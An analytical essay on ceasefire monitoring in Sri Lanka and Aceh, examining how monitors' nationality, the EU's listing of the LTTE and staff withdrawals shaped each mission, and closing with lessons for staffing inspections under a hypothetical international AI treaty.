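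Norway had also paid for the LTTE's peace secretariat, the office that handled its side of the negotiations. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid reported payments of 17.5 million kroner from 2002 to 2004 and expected the total to reach about 25 million a year later. SDAFA (2021) summarises a distinction by Kristine Höglund and Isak Svensson that applies to this kind of help. A mediator between a state and a rebel group can be "even-handed" and engage with both equally, or "equalising" and strengthen the weaker one. Either approach can bring accusations of bias, because equal treatment leaves the rebels at a disadvantage and extra help for them looks to the government like taking sides.

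Sinhalese critics saw the same favouritism in the monitors. Dayan Jayathileke, a political scientist at Colombo University, told Perera in 2003 that the mission suffered from a "wimp factor". It had asked to inspect the navy's logbooks after a clash at sea, and he doubted that it would ask the same of the Sea Tigers' commander. Sørbø and colleagues report that the share of Sri Lankans with a negative view of the mission's impartiality and effectiveness rose from around 15 per cent when it arrived to over 50 per cent in 2005. Support for Norway as facilitator fell from more than half the population to 13 per cent in 2005 and 10 per cent under Rajapaksa. In the January 2006 statement published by Finland Abroad, the five Nordic states nevertheless declared that the SLMM had "always enjoyed the full confidence of the affected populations". That was plainly untrue of the country as a whole, though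 it may have been close to the truth for Tamils in the north and east.

Public suspicion does not prove bias, and Sørbø and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Many of the Nordic monitors seem to have had some sympathy for the LTTE, and none of those interviewed by Sørbø and colleagues had a high opinion of the army. But the agreement and the mission's decisions tended to help the government, which could rearm freely and won the ruling on the sea. Monitors could therefore sympathise with one side while their work helped the other.

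Because Norway was outside the EU, its diplomats could still receive LTTE leaders in Oslo and pay for their secretariat, while a Swedish ministry could do neither. This made Norway more useful as a go-between, but it is less clear why it would make a Norwegian officer fairer than a Swedish one when ruling on an abduction. Norway had followed the EU's list until January 2006, and when it stopped, it emphasised that it still condemned all terrorism and stood with the EU against it. It also had more at stake in the talks than Sweden did, because their failure would also be its own. The state-run Daily News called the Norwegians "propagandists of, or apologists for, the LTTE", according to Lanka Business Online's *Sri Lanka state media slams Norway over peace bid*.

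If a government's acts make its nationals partial, both parties must be able to reject monitors on that ground. The LTTE could refuse Swedes, Danes and Finns because their governments had listed it as a terrorist organisation. Sri Lanka's government could refuse Norwegians because Norway had funded the LTTE's secretariat and, as the mediator, had an interest in being lenient with it. Together, the two parties would have had good grounds to reject 53 of the mission's 57 monitors, all but the four Icelanders.

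## What the loss of the EU monitors did to monitoring

The last Swedish, Danish and Finnish monitors left Sri Lanka at the end of August 2006. For a few days the mission had only 20 monitors, all Norwegian, and 14 of them worked in the north and east, according to Sachini Perera (2006), in *SLMM carries on with reduced staff*. The mission expected 10 Icelanders within the week, which would bring the total to 30, down from 57 before the withdrawal. Human Rights Watch (2008) also counts 20 Norwegians and 10 Icelanders, although it misdates the reduction to 2005, before the EU had listed the LTTE. The total of about 30 is firmer than the split between the two countries, since other evidence suggests that Iceland may have supplied only about five monitors and Norway the rest.

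These totals include people on leave. In mid-2006 the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission had 59 monitors, but only about 40 were at work at any one time. If the same share of the smaller mission was away, about 20 people remained to cover the north and east, run the headquarters in Colombo and talk to both parties.

The mission cut its district offices from six to four. Staff in Ampara took over Batticaloa, and staff in Vavuniya took over Mannar. The Vavuniya office was already responsible for monitoring the Vanni, the LTTE's northern stronghold, from the government's side of the line.

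The mission gave up its office in Batticaloa, the district with the most complaints. People there filed 3,815 over the life of the mission, 29 per cent of the total, according to Sørbø and colleagues. The mission merged the office just before the fighting there intensified. A United Nations report describes almost daily shelling in Batticaloa from October 2006 to June 2007.

The Trincomalee team also moved, to the inland town of Habarana, but because of the fighting. The mission's spokesman, Omarsson, said in early September that its methods would not change. Two weeks earlier, however, he had told AFP that the mission might not be able to monitor every incident it knew about, Lanka Business Online reported.

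### What the smaller mission recorded

On 26 September the new head of mission, Solvberg, sent both parties a report on the fighting since 22 July. He accused both of launching major offensives and restricting the monitors' access to the affected areas, according to an American embassy cable on WikiLeaks (2006). The Daily Star's *Lankan military, rebels violate truce* (2006) reported his ruling that the army had broken the truce by capturing LTTE territory on the southern side of Trincomalee harbour. Even with half its staff, the mission could identify an offensive that had moved the front line.

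The mission could also rule on air raids from a distance. In November, BBC Sinhala's *A9 closure a 'CFA violation'* (2006) reported the mission as saying that its monitors did not need to visit a bombed site to know that the attack had broken the truce. But such a ruling contained much less than one based on a visit. In August, monitors had checked the bombed site in Mullaitivu for signs of military training, which they could hardly have done from Colombo.

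A shortage of staff hindered the monitoring of smaller incidents more, because monitors had to go and ask people what had happened. In May 2006, for example, attackers in Jaffna targeted shopkeepers who had kept their shops open during a general strike. Monitors went to the scene to make inquiries, since they could not have ruled on the case by watching the front line.

In November 2006 shelling nearly hit the head of mission at Pooneryn, in LTTE territory. In December the mission suspended its work in the north and east and gathered its monitors in Colombo. It later asked for an air force helicopter to take Solvberg to the Vanni to discuss resuming work with Tamilselvan. The government refused without giving a reason, according to The Sunday Times' *Truce monitors’ chopper request turned down* (2007). Sørbø and colleagues describe a retreat to Colombo in 2007, probably part of the same suspension.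 The mission said it retreated because the parties had not kept their security guarantees.

By 21 January 2007 the mission had 34 monitors and planned to return all but four to the field. The parties had reopened all of the north and east to them except the Muhamalai front line in Jaffna and Vakarai, a coastal area of Batticaloa district. The army had captured Vakarai two days earlier. An estimated 7,000 people from there had arrived elsewhere in the district, and the mission sent two monitors.

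The mission handed over its last ruling in April. On 12 May it told both parties that it would issue no more rulings but would still accept complaints, according to Lanka Business Online's *Nordic monitors to stop Sri Lanka truce violation rulings* (2007). In its final report, published in 2010 and quoted by Sørbø and colleagues, the mission explained that the number of violations had made it "futile to monitor and report on a detailed level".

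Comparing the number of rulings before and after the withdrawal is therefore of little use. Sørbø and colleagues reproduce the mission's average number of rulings per week for each calendar year. The average fell in 2007, even though the country was by then at war. The parties had often stopped reporting incidents, the monitors had spent weeks in Colombo, and the mission made no rulings for the last eight months of the year. The average for 2006 is not much more helpful, because it combines eight months at full strength with four months at about half strength.

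The LTTE eventually complained about the silence too. In November 2007 its leader, Prabhakaran, said the mission had failed to speak out against the government's violations, according to Dawn's *Lanka peace monitors at a loss* (2007). Once the government began capturing territory and bombing from the air, the LTTE had more to gain from a thorough record than it had in the years when most rulings went against it.

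### Lost staff or war

Open fighting resumed in July 2006, a few weeks before the EU monitors left, so either the fighting or their departure could have caused any change in the mission's work that autumn. The timing and immediate cause of each loss of monitoring help to separate the two effects.

| What the mission lost | When | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols on navy ships | May 2006 | Sea Tiger attack on ships carrying monitors |
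| Access to Muttur, south of Trincomalee | August 2006 | Government refusal |
| Separate offices for Batticaloa and Mannar | By early September 2006 | Departure of the EU monitors |
| Base in Trincomalee | By early September 2006 | Fighting |
| All fieldwork in the north and east | December 2006 to January 2007 | Lack of security |
| Rulings | After April 2007 | Number of violations |

Only the merging of offices clearly resulted from the EU monitors' withdrawal. The mission lost its naval patrols and its access to Muttur before the Swedish, Danish and Finnish monitors left.

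The killings at Muttur are the best test of what a full mission could do in a war. In early August 2006 gunmen executed seventeen local employees of the French charity Action Contre la Faim in their compound there. The government kept the monitors out, and having another 50 would not have got them through the checkpoint. On 29 August Henricsson ruled that the government's forces were responsible, although his staff had not examined the site.

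The table probably understates the effect of losing staff. When a party refuses access, the mission complains and newspapers report it, but if a monitor in Ampara has no time to drive to Batticaloa about a missing teenager, there may be no record of the missed visit. Sørbø and colleagues do say that after the withdrawal the mission's presence in the field became "very limited" and it could not follow events closely.

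The workload had also outgrown the mission before the EU monitors left. In its slides, the SLMM recorded 454 killings from January to May 2006, about three a day, and proposed adding 15 monitors and then another 25. The mission had started in 2002 with 23 people. Thirty monitors might have been enough for the early truce, although even then the first head of mission soon asked for more than 23.

Norway had two reasons for leaving some posts empty: conditions for monitoring were poor, and it wanted to teach the LTTE a lesson. These reasons do not fit together well, because empty posts could teach the LTTE a lesson only if monitors there would still have been of some use. Norway may have believed that they would have achieved a little, but too little to justify the risk of sending them.

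In *When the Going Gets Tough* (2015), Kristine Höglund and Marcus Wennerström used their survey and interviews to trace how the monitors' views of the mission's mandate and organisation changed as the conflict did. They concluded that a civilian mission can strengthen peace while the parties are making progress, but that it "basically loses its potential" when relations worsen and fighting escalates.

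This supports the view that the war caused most of the damage to monitoring. But the war and the withdrawal came so close together that monitors could hardly have separated their effects. Almost everyone who served after August 2006 came from Norway or Iceland, so comparing early and late monitors partly means comparing nationalities. The monitors may also find it easier to blame the war than their own methods for the mission's failure.

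### What a full mission might have changed

If the EU monitors had stayed and the LTTE had let them work, the mission would very likely have recorded more. The difference would have been greatest between September 2006 and April 2007, when the mission was still issuing rulings, except during the weeks when all the monitors were in Colombo. In January 2007, two monitors had to deal with 7,000 people from Vakarai. A full team based in Batticaloa could have asked many more of them about the shelling and about whether the LTTE had stopped them from leaving. A larger staff might also have kept issuing rulings for longer, because the mission gave the number of violations as its reason for stopping.

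Civilians probably also lost some protection, because there were fewer monitors in fewer offices to intervene on their behalf. Human Rights Watch considered the mission deeply flawed even at full strength, but credited individual monitors with protecting people on their own initiative. Sørbø and colleagues mention children whom the LTTE released after monitors intervened, though nobody has established how many.

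A full mission is much less likely to have slowed the return to war. The mission's main success had been preventing accidental clashes. Once, at a checkpoint on the way to the Catholic shrine at Madhu, thousands of angry pilgrims faced increasingly nervous soldiers until monitors calmed things down. Monitors can help when neither side wants a fight, but by the summer of 2006 both sides were attacking on purpose.

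The dispute over the sluice at Mavil Aru shows how little the monitors could do even when the mission had its full staff. In late July, Henricsson went to Trincomalee and Norway's envoy Hanssen-Bauer dealt with the LTTE in Kilinochchi. According to Sørbø and colleagues, they persuaded the LTTE to pull back, but the government launched its ground offensive anyway. The dispute that had supposedly caused the fighting was close to a settlement by then.

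More monitors would have produced more evidence of abuses, which foreign governments could have used to put pressure on Colombo, but later events give little reason to think such pressure would have worked. In early 2009 the EU delayed a decision on Sri Lanka's trade preferences, and the International Monetary Fund held back a loan the country badly needed. Sørbø and colleagues found that neither step had a discernible effect on the offensive. The government was winning and had the support of India and China.

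Verjee notes that ceasefires with outside monitors generally last longer. Parties that intend to keep a truce are also more likely to accept monitors and let them work, so this pattern does not establish that monitors prolong truces or that halving the SLMM shortened Sri Lanka's. Verjee adds that researchers understand little about how monitors' routine work affects whether the parties comply. Fighting in Sri Lanka had surged while 57 monitors were in place, and Sørbø and colleagues judge that the mission never had much influence on either side's military plans.

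### The government ends the truce

In December 2006 Hanssen-Bauer offered to withdraw the whole mission, at a meeting attended by the president's brother Basil Rajapaksa. The government replied that a channel to the LTTE could still be useful because nobody knew how the war would turn out. The LTTE also wanted the monitors to stay. One head of mission later told Sørbø and colleagues that if the monitors had gone home, people would have accused them of ending the ceasefire, "so we had to stay somehow". At the end of 2007, according to Dawn, the mission was still waiting in case the two sides fought each other to exhaustion.

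By then the government had less need of a channel to the LTTE. It had driven the LTTE out of the east by July 2007 and was preparing an offensive in the north. On 2 January 2008 a bomb on an army bus in Colombo killed a soldier and three civilians, and hours later the government announced that it was leaving the Ceasefire Agreement. The LTTE also had the right to end the agreement but never used it. The LTTE's refusal of EU nationals had shrunk the mission, but the mission closed because the government withdrew from the agreement, and it would have closed for the same reason if it had still had 57 members.

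The Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission shut at seven in the evening on 16 January. In its farewell statement, it said it had been present in the north and east "every single day for nearly six years", which is hard to reconcile with the weeks its monitors had spent in Colombo. It also said it was convinced that the conflict could not be solved by military means, but the army defeated the LTTE sixteen months later.

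Violence rose quickly after the monitors left, to a level not seen during the ceasefire, according to Nonviolent Peaceforce (2008). This is weak evidence that the monitors had been limiting the violence, because the government ended the truce just as it was about to begin its campaign in the north.

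## Why neither side rejected a nationality in Aceh

In the summer of 2006, while the LTTE was forcing monitors from EU states out of Sri Lanka, monitors from EU states were still working in Aceh with both parties' consent. Indonesia had objected to an all-European mission before the AMM existed, but neither it nor GAM appears to have refused any nationality once the mission began. Schulze, Braud and Grevi, Feith and the International Crisis Group all describe difficulties between the mission and the parties, but none mentions one over the monitors' nationalities. An open refusal would very likely appear in at least one of these accounts, though an official could still have asked quietly for fewer people from some country.

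### The complaints that came closest

Some people on both sides did accuse the AMM of exceeding its powers. In February 2006 the head of its team in South Aceh suggested that a campaign to split a new province off from Aceh would interfere with the Helsinki agreement. This annoyed district council leaders, and the mission was accused of meddling in Indonesia's domestic affairs. A month later Feith proposed that GAM drop the word *merdeka*, or "independence", from its name and that SIRA, a group linked to GAM, drop "referendum" from its own. Both organisations objected at once, while members of parliament in Jakarta supported him. The International Crisis Group, which described both disputes in a March 2006 briefing, thought the AMM had irritated the two sides about equally and still had a good reputation as a neutral arbiter.

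The South Aceh dispute could most easily have become a dispute about nationality, because people who complain of foreign meddling may soon ask which foreigners are doing it. But the quarrel was with district politicians, and nothing in the briefing suggests that the national government, which had invited the monitors, took up their complaint.

The AMM removed one monitor for sexual misconduct and apologised to the Acehnese people. Because it acted promptly, neither party had to demand the dismissal, and the case remained about one person's behaviour rather than their nationality.

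### How the AMM mixed its monitors

The AMM began with 125 monitors from the EU and 93 from ASEAN. Planners had agreed in August 2005 that they would work in mixed teams, not national contingents. Braud and Grevi describe how the mission divided up its staff and its senior posts in the first months:

| Part of the mission | Size | Leadership and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in Banda Aceh | 57 staff | Dutch head, Thai principal deputy; departments under EU chiefs with ASEAN deputies |
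| 11 district offices | 11 monitors each | ASEAN team leaders in six, Europeans in five |
| Four mobile weapons teams | 9 monitors each | Mostly EU staff |

According to Feith, if a department head or team leader was Asian, the deputy was European, and vice versa. The mission was less evenly balanced than this rule implies, since Europeans held most of the senior posts at headquarters and ASEAN officers led mainly in the districts. One exception was probably the cell that compiled and analysed the mission's reports, whose chief Feith counts among the ASEAN staff. That job was influential because the contributing states relied on those reports to learn what was happening in Aceh.

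A Thai three-star general was the mission's principal deputy for the first six months, and a Malaysian two-star general then replaced him. Indonesia accepted the replacement as second-in-command even though it had some reason to be wary of a Malaysian, since members of GAM had lived in Malaysia for years.

The EU and ASEAN monitors also needed each other. The EU supplied the planning and most of the money, but few of its monitors spoke Indonesian, and Schulze reports a shortage of qualified interpreters. New monitors had only three days' training. Most of the ASEAN monitors could speak Indonesian, according to Feith, and many were Muslims, like most Acehnese. Most also had a military background and had served in other peacekeeping missions. If Indonesia or GAM had removed either group, the district offices would have lost skills that the remaining group could not easily replace.

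Mixed teams probably also made the mission's findings harder to dismiss. An Indonesian general who disliked a report could not easily call it European if a Filipino officer had helped write it, and a GAM commander could not blame ASEAN's deference to Jakarta if a Finn had visited the scene. The SLMM's monitors, by contrast, came from five countries in one region.

### How the Commission on Security Arrangements worked

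The AMM handled disputes mainly through the Commission on Security Arrangements, or COSA. Senior representatives of GAM, the government, the police and the army met weekly in Banda Aceh, with Feith as chair. The districts held similar meetings. Feith writes that both levels took decisions by consensus, and that the district meetings settled local problems before they grew and crowded the provincial agenda. COSA also kept each party informed of what the other was doing. At each meeting, for example, the AMM told GAM which troop withdrawals it had verified.

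The body worked by consensus. Its chairman, Feith, could issue binding rulings but rarely needed to. The International Crisis Group reported that up to early 2006 the AMM had mostly encouraged the parties to resolve their differences. The group thought the mission's prestige depended partly on not having to rule for one side.

This approach faced a test on 17 February 2006, when a group of men wrecked SIRA's office in Blang Pidie, in the south-west of the province. The men had once belonged to GAM, but they had surrendered during the military emergency, and the army had then trained them. The AMM investigated and found local officials responsible.

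COSA took up the case eight days after the attack, at a meeting that also discussed violence against AMM members. Aceh Kita's *AMM asks police to investigate attack on SIRA offices* (2006) reports that the AMM ruled the attack a violation of article 4.9 of the Helsinki memorandum, in which the government had agreed to disarm illegal groups. The AMM asked the government to investigate, discipline those involved and report back by 9 March, and to confirm in writing that it did not allow illegal armed groups.

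The AMM relied on article 4.9, so it could hold the government responsible without proving that the army had ordered the attack. The ruling gave GAM a public finding in its favour and let the government comply without admitting that it had sent the attackers. The International Crisis Group's briefing, published nearly three weeks after the deadline, does not mention whether the government replied.

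The monitors had already ruled once against each party in the mission's first weeks. On 14 September 2005, the day before the AMM formally began, Feith announced that GAM had seriously violated the agreement by shooting and wounding two soldiers near Lhokseumawe. He asked GAM to hand over the gunmen's names so the government could decide whether they should lose their amnesty. GAM's representative accepted the decision and expressed regret, Suud (2005) reported in *AMM considers GAM has violated agreement*.

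A month later, soldiers in Peudawa, East Aceh, arrested three GAM members. Their friends went to the army post to demand their release and came back that evening with more people. While the two sides were negotiating, a soldier opened fire. GAM's local spokesman first said that at least two men were wounded (Afrida, 2005, *Shootings mar Aceh disarmament*), but the final count was four. Within five days, Feith announced that the soldier had used disproportionate force and should be punished, and the army's commander in Aceh promised stern measures against anyone found guilty. Neither shooting interrupted GAM's disarmament (Afrida, 2005, *AMM urges punishment for rogue TNI personnel*).

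By mid-October, each side had lost a case and accepted the result. Schulze found that neither GAM nor the army challenged any of the AMM's rulings. In Sri Lanka, most rulings went against the LTTE, which made it much easier for the LTTE to suspect the monitors. The difference in rulings may simply reflect how the parties behaved, but it still affected how they saw the monitors.

The AMM ruled against GAM most often over weapons. A weapon counted towards the total of 840 only if it had a steel barrel and a steel chamber and could fire lethal ammunition. GAM handed in 1,018 weapons, and the AMM rejected 178 of them, more than one in six.

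The most serious disagreement came in November 2005. GAM replaced its representative on the weapons teams, and the new one announced that no weapons were left, but the EU monitors had seen more weapons. According to Schulze, the disarmament almost collapsed. This was a good opportunity for GAM to accuse Europeans of bias, since EU staff dominated the teams and were contradicting its representative. Instead, GAM surrendered 286 weapons that month and another 162 in December.

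### Explanations for the acceptance

Braud and Grevi, writing for the EU's own research institute in December 2005, say that the EU in association with ASEAN was "the only body acceptable to all parties". Alie (2006), in *Les accords de paix du 15 août 2005*, adds that Jakarta called on the EU with GAM's full support. She had worked for the AMM as a human rights specialist, so neither account comes from an outsider. But Braud and Grevi's claim fits the parties' positions in the Helsinki talks fairly well. It is impossible to know whether another combination would have worked, because the parties never tried one.

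The balance between Europeans and Asians is a weaker explanation for why both sides kept accepting the monitors. In March 2006 the AMM cut its monitors from about 220 to 85, and by the end it had only 29 from the EU and 7 from ASEAN. ASEAN's share had fallen from 43 per cent to 19 per cent, yet Indonesia seems to have raised no objection. The mix of nationalities probably mattered most before the parties had seen the monitors at work.

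Schulze puts more weight on impartial leadership, by Feith and by the mission as a whole. Some evidence supports this. Indonesia's justice minister, Hamid Awaluddin, told her that the AMM had pressed the government to keep to its timetable for the new law on governing Aceh without interfering in the law's substance. The World Bank reported that villagers in North Aceh who found a murder victim in December 2005 called in the AMM because they were uncomfortable reporting the body without the monitors present.

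Henricsson's impartiality did not keep him in his post in Sri Lanka, however, and the parties in Aceh disagreed about what impartiality required. Some GAM members blamed the AMM for letting parliament pass a law that gave Aceh less than the Helsinki memorandum had promised, while Awaluddin admired the AMM for leaving the law's content alone.

Early results gave both parties a reason to keep the mission going. Indonesia released 298 GAM prisoners two days after the signing and another 1,424 at the end of August. By the end of the year it had also withdrawn 25,890 soldiers and 5,791 police. In the first round of disarmament the AMM accepted 243 weapons, more than a quarter of the total. This reassured the government, since the previous peace process had begun to fail when GAM did not put its weapons beyond use in February 2003. The army was pleased too. Schulze explains that it measured victory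 in captured weapons, so it saw GAM's disarmament as completing its own campaign.

Refusing a nationality during those months would have hurt whichever side did it, because it would have interrupted the exchange of weapons for troop withdrawals. But that exchange was complete by the end of December 2005, and neither side refused a nationality in the eleven and a half months that followed. Fear of disrupting the exchange therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

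Schulze argues that the AMM succeeded mainly because both parties wanted the peace to work. Her other four reasons are impartial leadership, early support from individual EU states, the quick amnesty together with COSA, and the mission's restraint on human rights. She does not list the mix of nationalities. She says that copying the AMM elsewhere depends mainly on whether the conflict is ready for a settlement, not on the mission's "composition, structure or mandate". The Small Arms Survey (2009), a research project that studied former fighters in Aceh, also puts high-level commitment first among the reasons for the peace.

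GAM's response to setbacks is better evidence of its commitment to the agreement than the agreement's eventual success. In early 2006 the government's draft of the law on Aceh removed the right of independent candidates to stand in local elections, which was the only way for GAM's members to run without joining a national party. GAM's leaders told the International Crisis Group that this would reflect badly on Jakarta's good faith but would not make them resume fighting. Parliament then missed its deadline for passing the law by more than three months, and GAM still did not return to war. A movement that tolerated these setbacks was unlikely to break the agreement over a monitor's nationality.

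GAM was also too weak to refuse much. Its fighters had been close to starvation in some areas, and because it held no territory, it could not have copied the LTTE's tactic of withdrawing a security guarantee. After December 2005 it also had no weapons left to withhold. This helps explain GAM's behaviour but not Indonesia's. The government was responsible for the monitors' security and could have made work very difficult for monitors of any nationality it disliked.

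The mission's short mandate may have made Indonesia more tolerant of foreign monitors. Officials who resented them could expect most to leave within months, and their numbers did fall quickly. But every extension needed the government's agreement, which gave it a chance to ask for a different mix of monitors.

A short mission also leaves less time for disputes over monitors to arise. The AMM ended sixteen months after the agreement was signed. In Sri Lanka, neither party had refused a nationality or forced out a head of mission by June 2003, sixteen months after the Ceasefire Agreement. President Kumaratunga demanded Tellefsen's removal in October 2003, and the LTTE made its demand in 2006. If the SLMM had closed as early as the AMM did, it might have seemed to prove that everyone accepted Nordic monitors.

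Most of these explanations are compatible. The mix of EU and ASEAN monitors helped get the mission into Aceh, and the parties' commitment best explains why they accepted it afterwards. But GAM never had to decide what to do about monitors whose governments had labelled it a terrorist organisation.

### GAM and the EU's terrorist list

GAM was not on the EU's terrorist list when the EU added the LTTE in May 2006. There is no sign that GAM was listed before 2005, and the EU's spending suggests that it was not listed earlier in the peace process either. EU law would have forbidden giving GAM money if it had been on the list, but the European Commission helped to pay for the Helsinki talks. In September 2005, Braud and Grevi report, the Commission also proposed giving former GAM prisoners and fighters €600 each to help them return to their villages. The EU went on to fund help for the prisoners,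 while the Indonesian government took over the first payments to fighters.

The AMM therefore never faced the shock that broke the SLMM. Comparing Aceh with Sri Lanka, Schulze writes that the international proscription of the LTTE made EU involvement in Sri Lanka effectively impossible. This is hard to reconcile with her view that a mission's composition is not the key to its success. Perhaps composition matters a great deal, but only once a contributing state takes a position against one of the parties.

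If the EU had listed GAM in October 2005, GAM would have had much the same grievance as the LTTE. Well over half of the monitors, the head of the mission and most of the weapons experts would have come from states that had condemned it. If GAM had rejected the Europeans, the 93 ASEAN monitors could have stayed, far more than the 20 Norwegians and Icelanders left in Sri Lanka, but they would have needed new money and new weapons teams. GAM might instead have accepted the Europeans, because it was weak and wanted the agreement. We can't tell from what happened in Aceh which it would have done.

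The government faced no comparable shock either, although a dispute over Islamic law came closer. The law on governing Aceh, passed in July 2006, allowed the province to apply Islamic criminal law, including caning as a punishment. Members of the European Parliament asked why the AMM was silent about this. In December the EU wrote a paper setting out its concerns about corporal punishment, religious freedom and discrimination against women, but the AMM's mandate expired before the EU decided what to do next. If the EU had publicly condemned the law that summer, Indonesian politicians could have argued that its monitors were no longer neutral on a law whose passage they were supposed to monitor.

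### The price in human rights

The Helsinki memorandum gave the AMM the task of monitoring human rights in Aceh and providing assistance. On 9 September 2005, Amnesty International's *A briefing for EU and ASEAN countries* (2005) urged the mission to use this power fully. It called for public reports at least monthly, close attention to militias and a promise from the head of mission to denounce any abuses he learned of, and it warned against "silent witnesses". The same day, the EU adopted a mandate that limited human rights monitoring to the mission's other tasks, such as disarmament and troop withdrawals. Some member states had wanted active human rights monitoring to be central, but they settled for dealing with weapons and troops first.

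The mission's officials defended this as necessary. One senior official told Schulze that if the AMM had announced a focus on human rights in 2005, "we would have been finished". Since the violence in East Timor in 1999, many Indonesians, especially in the army, had come to see Western criticism on human rights as a deliberate attempt to keep their country weak. Pressure from the AMM on human rights would therefore have drawn attention to its Western monitors, whose nationality was most open to attack. The ASEAN monitors would have been harder to accuse of a Western agenda, but their governments traditionally stayed out of one another's internal affairs.

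Several members of the AMM disagreed with the policy. They told Schulze that colleagues ignored, sidelined or silenced them when they tried to raise human rights. One official called the mission's human rights work "weak, confused and aimless". GAM complained that the AMM was less forceful on human rights than on disarmament, and that it had not dealt with the pro-government militias. The mission could do little about the militias because its human rights mandate covered only abuses by GAM and the security forces. When Feith raised the militias at COSA, he proposed that they share in the money for returning fighters, and GAM refused.

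Victims of earlier abuses lost the most. The Helsinki memorandum promised Aceh a human rights court and a truth and reconciliation commission, but neither existed when the AMM left. On 14 December 2006, the day before the AMM's mandate ended, about a hundred people protested in Banda Aceh, most of them middle-aged women. One of them, Rukaya, said the security forces had killed her husband and two children, and that the mission should not leave with so many problems unsolved (Afrida and Sijabat 2006, *Acehnese demand justice as AMM leaves*).

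The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (2008), which had mediated the failed truce of 2002, found that two years after the disarmament, human rights and justice had advanced far less than the rest of the peace process. Accord (2008), a policy brief from the peacebuilding group Conciliation Resources, noted that the court and the commission still did not exist, although the agreement had set a twelve-month deadline. The brief blamed vague wording, resistance within the government, and the international community's unwillingness to press the issue. The AMM was only one part of that community, and EU officials pointed out that it had no direct role in setting up either body.

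The officials who defended the AMM's restraint were also defending their own decisions, and the mission never tested how much pressure Indonesia would accept. It could probably have applied more. The government put up with public rulings against its soldiers, and Feith recalls that it agreed more than once to joint COSA statements condemning the army for excesses committed after the agreement. In early 2006 the AMM found that police in Peudawa had used excessive force in a fatal assault on a motorcyclist, and it persuaded the local police chief to accept blame in writing.

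Those cases all concerned new abuses, and most involved men of fairly low rank. Trials for the killings of the 1990s could have implicated senior officers, whose cooperation the AMM needed for the troop withdrawals. The officials' caution was therefore reasonable in the autumn of 2005, but it is harder to justify after December, when the withdrawals were complete and GAM had no weapons left to withhold. By then the AMM risked less by speaking publicly about past abuses, though it also had less to offer the army in return for cooperation.

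## What a nationality veto would do to inspections under an AI treaty

No treaty yet sends foreign inspectors into data centres or AI laboratories, but researchers have described what they would do there. The simplest task is counting chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows where the chips are knows roughly who could train such a model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers the enforcement of American export controls, proposes that inspectors compare the chips in a building and their serial numbers with what the company has reported.

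Inspectors can be deceived even when they are only counting chips. The proposal cites a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who were accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with serial-number stickers replaced servers that had already gone to China, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors might also have to check the building itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre with its design, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections, to make sure it has no hidden rooms of undeclared chips.

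Laboratories would be a harder case, because much of what matters there is in code and in people's heads. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would give inspectors read-only access to a company's internal logs and communications, and let them question its staff. An inspector who reads a company's training code could learn how to build its models, whereas counting its chips shows how much computing power it has.

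### Who the inspectors would be

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 concentrate on verification methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes audits of major data centres and surprise inspections like those under the treaty banning chemical weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes jointly monitored gates to prevent chips from leaving a data centre unnoticed. On staffing, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a technical body with representatives from "certain signatory countries".

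The most detailed rules on nationality are in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It bans training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer needs written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be present at the site. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval. The two countries would also supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations.

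Under this arrangement, a party that refuses inspectors by nationality puts itself at a disadvantage. If China refused all American inspectors, nobody could give the American approval that each monitored training run in China needs, so China would have to stop those runs or openly break the treaty. Swiss inspectors could not replace the Americans, because the rule requires someone who represents the United States.

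The draft also allows challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where another party suspects a violation. Both the inspected party and the party that requested the visit must approve the team, which is drawn from lists of approved inspectors. This veto over inspectors adds little for the United States and China, the only initial members of the Executive Council. Every challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory without objecting to anyone on the team. The veto over inspectors would matter more for the other parties, which have no seat on the council.

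Past treaties suggest that who inspects depends heavily on the number of parties. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* (2026) covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral ones, they did so in 53 per cent of cases, and an international body inspected in the rest. *Who Watches?* points out that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

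If two powers inspect each other, refusing the other's nationals ends the inspections. An international inspectorate can send people of other nationalities instead, as Norway tried to do in Sri Lanka, so it is the better comparison with the ceasefire missions.

### When a contributing state joins export controls

The closest parallel to the EU listing would be a contributing state joining export controls or sanctions against one party's AI companies after inspections had begun. No AI inspectorate exists, so this has not happened, but a treaty with China would probably have to work alongside export controls. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China, and the Super Micro indictment concerns an alleged attempt to evade those restrictions. A summit between Presidents Trump and Xi led to a proposed dialogue on AI risks. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised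 both governments in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* to keep export controls out of that dialogue. They had in mind a modest exchange of technical practices, not a treaty. But if such talks led to inspections, the controls would still be in place and other states could join them at any time.

China would have signed the treaty knowing about the American controls, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by them. But a state that joined the controls later would be in the same position as Sweden, Denmark and Finland in 2006. Canada, for example, might supply a tenth of the inspectors and then, in the treaty's third year, join the American controls on a Chinese developer whose data centres Canadians inspect. China could then reuse the LTTE's argument about neutrality almost unchanged.

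China's case would be weaker than the LTTE's in that the EU listed the LTTE itself, while export controls usually restrict particular goods and companies. But it would also be stronger, because the inspectors would be collecting information used to enforce those controls. The serial numbers they use to check that a data centre has declared all its chips may also prove that someone smuggled one of them. A Canadian inspector who did the job perfectly could still bring home evidence against the company.

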